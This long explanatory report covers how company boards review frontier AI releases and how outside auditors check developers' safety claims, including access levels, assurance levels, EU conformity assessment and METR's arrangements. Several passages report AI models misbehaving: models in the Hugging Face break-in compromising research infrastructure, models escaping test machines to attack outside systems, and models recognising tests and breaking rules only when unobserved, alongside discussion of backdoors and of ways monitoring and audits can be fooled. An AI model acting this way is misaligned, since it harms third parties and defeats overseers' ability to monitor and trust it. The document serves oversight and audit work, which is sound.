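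The board's main decision is whether to accept the **residual risk**, which is the harm that managers still expect despite the safeguards. Managers should present that harm as a range and compare it with a limit the board has already set.

**Security of the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the company cannot recall the stolen copy. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs, and a rule that more than one person must approve access. Directors should ask how many people could copy the weights today and how far the last team hired to test the defenses got. Certificates such as ISO 27001 cover a company's general security management and do not show that the weights would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

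Outsiders may also know about weaknesses that managers have played down. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers said the company at first disregarded their reports. A list of unresolved outside warnings, with dates, would show the board this kind of neglect.

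A board should examine how the model is already being used inside the company, because staff may have used it for months before a release comes up for approval. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A board that relied on that framework alone could miss much of what the model was already doing.

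The file should therefore list each internal use, the model's permissions there, any safeguards staff have turned off, and unresolved alerts. It should also cover the model's influence on other models. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model to generate training data or grade another model's answers. Without such a record, a company could withdraw a model but leave in place the faults it had passed on to its successor.

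**The board should read the outside assessors' findings in their own words.** Managers can summarise a report accurately and still leave out how little the assessors were able to see. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 5 December 2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, directors should not rely on a summary written by only one side. The assessors should send the board their full report, with a page on what they asked to see, what they received and what the company removed.

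**Staff dissent** needs its own place in the file, as the *Times* investigation shows. Two OpenAI employees warned in emails that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives dismissed the warnings, replying that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. A director who had read the warnings and the reply could at least have asked whether keeping the release date was worth the risk.

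The formal dissent report will miss some concerns, since its author may not know what worries an engineer on another team. Staff need a way to write to the committee without going through the executives they are criticising, and they need to know that they can use it safely. In their letter to the committee, Korbak and colleagues complain that unclear rules have left employees guessing what might get them dismissed. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme.

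The board should also know who is responsible for assessing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed. An up-to-date list of the people who do the work, including recent departures, would quickly settle such a dispute for directors.

The board should examine the legal filings that are due. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory of the Code must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The company's lawyers should list each filing with its deadline and attach the draft. Directors can then check whether the company is about to break the law and whether it is telling officials the same thing as its board. If the board's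 file gives a range for residual risk and the draft filing gives only the lowest figure, someone should explain why.

**Conditions for withdrawal.** OpenAI's framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A board can make these conditions more useful by attaching a number, a named person and a deadline to each. OpenAI's training guidelines come close to this, since an affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. For a released model, the file should also explain how staff would switch it off, how long that would take and when they last rehearsed it. A company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so the case for releasing it that way has to be stronger.

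### A residual-risk example

The figures in this example are invented. A company expects 1,000 malicious requests a month for help with breaking into computer networks. Its filter stopped 98% of the attacks in testing, so managers expect 20 requests to get through. They estimate that 10% of those will lead to a successful attack, which makes two attacks a month:

1,000 × 2% × 10% = 2.

The 98% comes from a sample. Suppose the testers tried 200 attacks and the filter stopped 196. A filter that really stops only 95% would do at least that well by luck about one time in 40. Statisticians therefore put the lower end of a 95% confidence interval at roughly 95%. At that rate, 50 requests get through and five attacks succeed:

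1,000 × 5% × 10% = 5.

Now suppose the board decided six months earlier to accept no more than three successful attacks a month. To meet that limit, the filter would need to stop at least 97% of requests, and 200 trials are too few to establish that it does. Directors can see this if the managers report the range, but if they report only the best estimate, the model passes.

| Invented test result | Share stopped | Requests that get through | Successful attacks a month |
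|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 200 trials | 98% | 20 | 2 |
| Lower limit, 200 trials | 95% | 50 | 5 |
| Best estimate, 2,000 trials | 98% | 20 | 2 |
| Lower limit, 2,000 trials | 97.3% | 27 | 2.7 |

Directors can also use the range to choose what to do next. They could ask for 2,000 trials. If the filter again stops 98%, the lower limit rises to about 97.3% and the model passes even on the pessimistic figure. Or they could approve a smaller release, with no more than 600 malicious requests a month, which would lower the pessimistic estimate to three attacks, within the limit.

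Without a limit set in advance, the board cannot determine from the same numbers whether the risk is acceptable. Managers who had already scheduled a launch could argue that five attacks a month is small compared with worldwide cybercrime. They might be right, but they would be choosing the standard after seeing the result.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It assumes that real attackers resemble the testers and that each attempt is independent, although criminals who find a way past a filter tend to share it. The 10% success rate is also an estimate, and if the true figure is 20%, the pessimistic total doubles to ten. A monthly limit also doesn't make sense for every harm. A board might tolerate a few extra break-ins at small businesses, but it could hardly accept any engineered epidemics. For dangers of that size, directors need evidence that several independent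 safeguards would all have to fail before the harm could occur, and they may reasonably refuse approval without it.

### Who checks the file before the board sees it

Banks use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's guidance says these people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives presumably had the expertise, but the executives could ignore them.

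Many companies organise such challenge through the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the managers who build and sell a product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who question the first. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. At a frontier developer, the three lines would be the training team, the safety reviewers and an audit team whose head the chief executive cannot dismiss alone.

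The Federal Reserve expects internal auditors to evaluate whether risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. Before a release, they could confirm that the scores in the file match the original logs and that nobody deleted an objection. They do not need to repeat the capability tests. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has argued that frontier developers need internal audit partly because it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. The internal checking team in the White House accord could do this work if it is independent of the people who design the controls.

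The three-lines model has a mixed record in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had given banks false comfort. Responsibility had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge revenue-earning staff. The revised US guidance also puts less weight on organisational structure, holding that the quality of validation depends instead on the rigour of the review. Directors should therefore ask for examples of decisions that reviewers changed. A reviewer who has changed none in two years may have no influence, although it is possible, if unlikely, that none needed changing.

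### The meeting and its outcome

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had approved it in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, without papers and without having read the agreement. An AI release raises different questions, but directors who first see the evidence at the meeting will have just as little chance to find a mistake in it.

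A week is a reasonable minimum for the committee to read a full file, and a late change to the evidence should restart that week unless the committee agrees otherwise. The head of the product can present the case for release. The head of safety should present the risks separately, and the author of the dissent report should speak without needing either of them to approve the slides.

The committee should then meet the outside auditor alone, and after that the safety staff, with no executives in the room. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet periodically in separate sessions with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors. In each private session, the committee can ask what the person would have written if no manager was going to read it. Holding these sessions regularly protects the staff, because nobody has to reveal that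 they have a complaint by asking for a meeting.

The committee can approve, approve with conditions, defer or refuse. If it approves, the model can go ahead for the stated uses. If it sets conditions, each one needs an owner, a date and a consequence. In the invented example, a condition might cap access until 2,000 trials are complete and close the service if the lower limit then falls below 97%. If the committee defers, it names the missing evidence and keeps the model offline in the meantime. If it refuses, the model or its safeguards must change, because more paperwork will not be enough.

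OpenAI's executives have made decisions of the last two kinds. In August 2026 they deferred the company's largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, pausing it while the company strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Their cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a month later was closer to a refusal, because the problem lay in how the model behaved.

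The minutes should record the reasons as well as the vote. A good entry includes the limit that applied, the evidence that persuaded the committee, the strongest objection and why the majority rejected it. Directors may find this uncomfortable, since a court could later read their reasons for accepting a risk that turned out badly. But minutes that show no discussion of safety can also count against directors, as in the Blue Bell case. With the reasons on record, directors at the next meeting can also see which new facts would undo the decision.

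### Changes that reopen the decision

An approval covers one model, with certain safeguards, for certain users. Under OpenAI's framework, staff update a model's report for EU purposes when the basis for accepting its risk has weakened materially, for example because more training changed its capabilities, the company built it into a riskier product, or a serious incident happened. The board should reopen its decision after any of these events, and also if someone finds a new way past the safeguards, the weights are stolen, or an outside assessor's finding contradicts the approval file.

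Changes to how a model is deployed can affect risk as much as changes to the model itself. A company might leave the weights unchanged but give the model access to customers' email, let it work alone for longer, or open it to anonymous users. In the invented example, tripling the malicious requests to 3,000 a month would raise the pessimistic estimate from five attacks to 15, even if the filter performed as well as before.

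Some problems should stop the model before the committee can meet. The training guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new fault, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case. A board can give a named safety officer the power to pause released models for the same reason, and then decide within days whether to lift the pause.

Time alone should also trigger a review, because attackers learn and new tools appear. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for signatories to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception avoids duplicate work, but if the launch slips, the old model could stay in use with an out-of-date report. A board that copies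 the rule should therefore set an expiry date for the exception.

### Can directors judge this, and can they do it in time?

Boards in other industries make technical decisions without doing the technical work themselves. Directors of a drug company cannot run a clinical trial, but they can ask whether it met the goal set beforehand, whether the statisticians agree, and what happened to the patients who dropped out. In the residual-risk example, the most important question only required comparing two numbers, five and three. Critics still reasonably doubt that directors can judge an AI model, since most have never trained one. If directors do not understand the evidence, their vote could be worse than no vote, because it would lend their authority to whatever the managers had already decided.

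The board's review works only if someone on the committee knows enough to recognize a well-worded but poor answer. A machine learning professor chairs OpenAI's committee, but one expert can be wrong or unavailable, and the other members may defer to him. Two directors with relevant knowledge would be safer. The committee also needs a budget for its own adviser, who should be independent of the product team.

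Approval is harder when qualified experts disagree. Directors cannot settle a scientific dispute about whether a model is hiding its abilities, and they should not pretend to, but they can decide which side has the burden of proof. If the company's rule is to treat a model as dangerous until the evidence rules that out, an unresolved dispute leads to tighter safeguards or a delay. Without such a rule, the people with the most confidence and the nearest deadline are likely to get their way.

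A more practical worry is that review would be too slow. Developers update their models constantly, and a committee that needed a week's notice for every change would either bring the company's work to a halt or stop reading the papers. The notice period would also delay urgent repairs, which could leave users less safe.

Boards can avoid this by approving limits rather than every update. The committee might let managers release new versions without a vote as long as test scores stay below a stated level, the safeguards do not weaken and the users remain the same. A version outside those limits would need a full file and a vote. In an emergency, two or three directors could meet within 48 hours. The Federal Reserve's guidance has a similar exception for banks, which generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need forces them to start earlier, they should tell the people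 affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

If managers can release minor updates without board approval, they can misuse that freedom without breaking any rule. Ten updates that each make a model 3% more capable on some dangerous task would together make it about 34% more capable. Managers should therefore compare each new version with the last one the board approved, not with the previous release.

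## What does an external audit involve, step by step?

The company supplies everything in a board's decision file except the outside assessors' findings. An external audit compares that material with the records and systems behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this could work for AI. It defines a frontier AI audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

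In a hypothetical example, a developer uses AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to write much of its code. The developer claims that the agents stay within their permissions and that a person reviews every serious alert about them within an hour. An auditor has to establish whether both claims are true.

### Appointment and conflict checks

Before signing a contract, the auditor and the company check for conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, frontier companies may not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and accepts no payment that depends on its findings.

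Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Many frontier AI experts own shares in a frontier company, and former employees of a private company can find it hard to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclose them. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job without leading the audit. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors could struggle to stay under such a limit because there are few frontier developers.

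A company can weaken the audit at this stage by hiring a good firm with the wrong skills. In the invented case, the team needs both people who can attack computer systems and people who can trace a management decision. If the company hires these specialists under separate contracts, each may do sound work while nobody examines how their findings fit together. Brundage and colleagues therefore want one lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit and to see what the security testers found.

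### Criteria and scope

The auditor needs criteria for judging the evidence. These can come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set that was detailed enough for frontier AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

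Auditors can test a company's claims only if they are specific. An auditor can disprove a claim that serious alerts are reviewed within an hour by finding one that waited until morning, but can't disprove "we monitor our agents responsibly". Because a company could make failing the audit almost impossible by keeping its claims vague, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply legal requirements and good industry practice as well. Auditors should also write down what would count as a failure before they see any results. In the invented case, the company and the auditor need to agree on what makes an alert "serious", or the company could later downgrade the ones it missed.

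The scope determines which models, systems and teams the auditor examines. The easiest thing for a company to offer is its main public product, which it has already prepared for outside scrutiny. But it probably also has unreleased research models, special versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part the auditor examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the public service may be well protected while the servers that store the model weights are not. A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage as part of an agent that chains together many actions.

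To check the claim about permissions, the auditor needs a scope that covers every internal agent, including any that researchers run outside the usual tools. The contract should also let the auditor widen the search if early findings give reason to look elsewhere. A fixed list of systems prevents this, and a short deadline can too.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares audits that last a fixed period, audits that continue until the team has met agreed completion criteria, and a permanent presence. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but the team may run out of time just as it finds something unexpected. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, their time on site grew from a planned two days to six.

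### Access to the model

The auditor and the developer next negotiate how much of the model the auditor may see. With **black-box** access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. **Grey-box** access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With **white-box** access, the auditor can inspect the weights, follow the calculations that lead to an answer, and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds **outside-the-box** access, which covers information about the model such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

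An auditor who can only query the model cannot answer some important questions. The auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. If a particular phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, the auditor will probably never find it by asking ordinary questions. The auditor also cannot tell from queries why the model refused a request. The refusal may come from a separate filter, in which case the model could still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who bypasses the filter or steals the weights. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

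White-box access helps with all of these. The auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, which is faster and more reliable than guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to check whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only hid it behind refusals, since a hidden ability can return after a small amount of training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors query the system itself, so their results reflect how it behaves in practice. The same approach works whatever the model's internal design, and the company exposes fewer secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are useful but too weak on their own. In the invented case, the auditor needs to watch the agents at work, but queries could not establish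 whether a person had read the alerts.

Developers have good reason to worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. Auditors can also work in the company's offices on company laptops. A company can still restrict the audit by capping the number of queries, providing only the version with its safeguards switched on, or granting access only a few days before the launch.

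### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and breadth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Readers have to take less on trust at higher levels. A high level does not mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor may conclude | Deception the auditor could detect |
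|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Whether the evidence supports claims about one system, assuming the company's statements are true | Very little; mostly honest mistakes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases, decision records and samples of logs; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Whether the company followed its stated practices in the areas sampled | Selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice |
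| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; any company activity | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether claims hold across the company and continue to hold | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Full view of systems, computing hardware and governance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company complies even if it is trying to cheat | Deliberate deception with large resources behind it, such as secret models |

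At AAL-1, the hypothetical company's auditor could test one agent, read the monitoring policy and ask key staff how the policy works, but would have to trust the company's list of agents. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model under test is the one in use. These checks could expose carelessness or selective reporting of results that flatter the company, but probably not a long-running cover-up, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying.

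An AAL-3 auditor would look for undisclosed training runs by accounting for the company's computing power. This depends on monitoring equipment that nobody has tampered with. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to exploit any weakness. Even AAL-4 auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or hardware altered before delivery.

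In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026, but judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits and so could benefit from demand for them. Still, even their highest cost estimate is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

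Some arrangements have since gone further than AAL-1. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive has committed to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. These arrangements match AAL-2 or higher in duration. But Apollo's team will examine only whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also have to cover the company's wider practices.

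### Documents and interviews

Auditors usually start with documents, partly because these show where to look next. In the invented case, they need the monitoring policy, the full log of alerts, the record of who reviewed each alert and when, and any incident reports. They should choose a random sample of alerts from the full log themselves, because the company could select ones that staff handled well. Even a random sample would miss problems that never triggered an alert, so the auditors should also compare the log with server records of what the agents did.

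Charnock and colleagues point out that a company's test records may show that its staff used weak attacks or left out part of the system. They also note that companies have a reason to resist sharing board minutes or incident reports, because a court may then be able to order their disclosure. The company's lawyers may therefore offer summaries or heavily redacted copies. Financial auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow established practice of this kind and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

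Interviews can reveal practices that nobody wrote down. For example, a log might accurately show that staff closed every alert within an hour, but a night-shift engineer might explain that people close alerts in batches without reading them because there are too many. The company's claim that staff review every alert would then be false.

Interviews work only if the auditor can choose whom to see, including junior staff, and meet them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see. Staff who fear losing their jobs may withhold information even if the company has not forbidden them to speak.

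### Tests of the model and its controls

The auditor can test whether agents stay within their permissions by giving them tasks that would be easier if they broke a rule and counting how often they break it. The result depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. OpenAI has observed that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps, but never complete it in a simpler one. An auditor who accepts a basic harness from the company could therefore report that a model lacks an ability it has.

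The test questions also need protection. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. The auditor can also plant distinctive text in the questions. If a later model reproduces that text, its developer probably trained it on the test, and a good score on that test means little.

Testing only the finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened well before release. Apollo's *All Science Papers* proposes letting outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used in its training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer this service itself, but the OpenAI models behind the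 break-in were in internal testing at the time, which supports its argument.

To test a control, the auditor might have an agent attempt a harmless imitation of a forbidden action, then observe whether the monitor flags it, whether the alert reaches a person, and how long that takes. If the auditor tests only the monitor, an alert that sits unread overnight will still count as a success. Live tests can also set off false alarms, so the company may want to label the auditor's activity. But if the people who review alerts can see the label, the auditor learns nothing about how they handle a real alert.

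### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor gives the agents 300 opportunities to exceed their permissions, and none of them does. This is good evidence that violations are uncommon in situations like these, but it does not show that they never happen. If agents really broke the rules 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Such a lucky run is unlikely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

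The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives, for small rates, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditor therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials, ten times as many. Even that may not be enough for a heavily used system. If the company's agents encounter a million such situations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 violations.

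The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but test questions often are not. An auditor might write 30 scenarios and produce ten slightly different versions of each. If all ten versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

Usually the versions are only partly alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes match, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective number of trials is

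300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55,

which supports a limit of about 5.5%. A clean result also makes *ρ* impossible to estimate from the data, because every outcome is the same. The auditor has to judge it from how similar the scenarios are, and a company that supplies the scenarios may prefer a generous judgement.

A model that recognises tests can undermine the result much more seriously. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's 300 trials, only 30 of them test its normal behaviour. The chance that all 30 are clean is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and the auditor would then report a failure rate below 1% when the real one was 5%. More trials would help in this case because some of them would go unrecognised, but they would not help if the model recognised every test.

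Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model mentioned being under evaluation in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% after one stage of training. The model may have suspected it more often without saying so. Auditors can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, make tests more like real work, and compare test results with records of actual use.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built. In the invented case, the auditor should therefore report that this version of the agents committed no violations in 300 trials, and should describe the kind of trial, how similar the trials were, and how often the model appeared to suspect a test. Reporting that the agents stay within their permissions would go beyond the evidence.

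### From draft findings to follow-up

The auditor then shows the company a draft so that staff can correct factual errors and supply evidence the team missed. Suppose the draft states that four of the 50 sampled alerts waited longer than an hour. If the company can prove that one timestamp was wrong, the auditor should change the figure to three, but it should refuse if the company only wants the delays described as "isolated". Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's objections, including them in the final record where appropriate, and sending unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration. The contract also needs a deadline for objections, so that the company can't keep contesting the draft until after it has released the model.

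Some companies will fix a fault before the report comes out. That makes people safer, but the report should still describe the original fault so that readers don't overestimate how well the company manages without an auditor. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The auditor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed material affects the conclusions.

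Brundage and colleagues want the report to contain the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. It should also list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. Directors, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Norms for what to disclose still vary. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* attributes this to the different positions and interests of developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers.

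Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response to the audit report. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The auditor should then repeat the tests the system failed, because a company can easily accept a recommendation, set no date for acting on it, and replace the system before anyone checks.

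An audit finding, like a board's approval, applies only to the system as it was at the time. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and its safety settings, and withdrawing or downgrading the conclusion when these change. They suggest reviewing matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examining training runs and releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time.

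### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of check, called conformity assessment, for high-risk systems. Before putting a system on the market, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, without outside involvement. It examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark, which is also found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

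This self-assessment route covers most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. For example, a company that sells a program to rank job applicants can assess the program without an external auditor. The company takes legal responsibility for the declaration, and national authorities can later demand the documents and order the company to correct or withdraw the program.

A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess products, takes part in two main situations. The first involves biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The second involves products that already need outside approval under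 their own safety laws, as many medical devices do. The notified body then checks the AI requirements as part of that approval.

A notified body assessing a biometric system can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. It can also gain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the assessment starts with outside-the-box access and moves to white-box access only if necessary.

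None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. The European Commission had proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that these were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

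Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that such a change triggers all the duties, including conformity assessment. A hiring program on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain unassessed for years if its maker changed little, while a similar product launched a month later would need an assessment.

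Conformity assessment does not apply to general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. This testing is closer to an evaluation than an audit. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues.

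### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many companies point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that they manage AI responsibly. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published this standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The company must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds.

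A private certification body first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. By issuing a certificate, it attests that, within a stated scope, the management system met the standard when the auditors sampled it. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not mean that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and does not require the certification body to try to break through a model's safeguards. The company proposes the scope, which may cover only one product or office, and can exclude some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies the choice. A customer should ask for the scope and the list of excluded controls as well as the certificate. In the EU, a certificate does not replace conformity assessment, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the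 official standards that create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The invented developer could hold a certificate even if its staff sometimes reviewed alerts late, as long as it had a working process for noticing and correcting the delays. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its test machines had internet access by mistake, which allowed models to break into the systems of three organisations. That does not make the certificate false, but a customer would have been wrong to read it as a guarantee that Anthropic could contain its models.

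## What have outside assessors found, and on what terms?

Until the autumn of 2026, METR, the best-known outside assessor of frontier AI, worked on terms that let companies suppress its findings. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In June 2026, it published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had informally agreed to check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

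Anthropic had wider powers over a METR review that appeared on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the company's August risk report under an older agreement. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same. An unused veto can still influence a report, because the writers know the veto exists when they choose their words.

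### The terms since October 2026

Anthropic had announced better terms for future work five days before that review came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a METR team "employee-like access" and commits METR to publishing its risk assessments. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

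Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority and have the legal power to demand records, but METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement, and no law requires the company to answer their questions or let them stay.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined deception and offensive hacking, among other things. Testers working on those terms can say a lot about a model but much less about how the company built it or what its staff decided during development.

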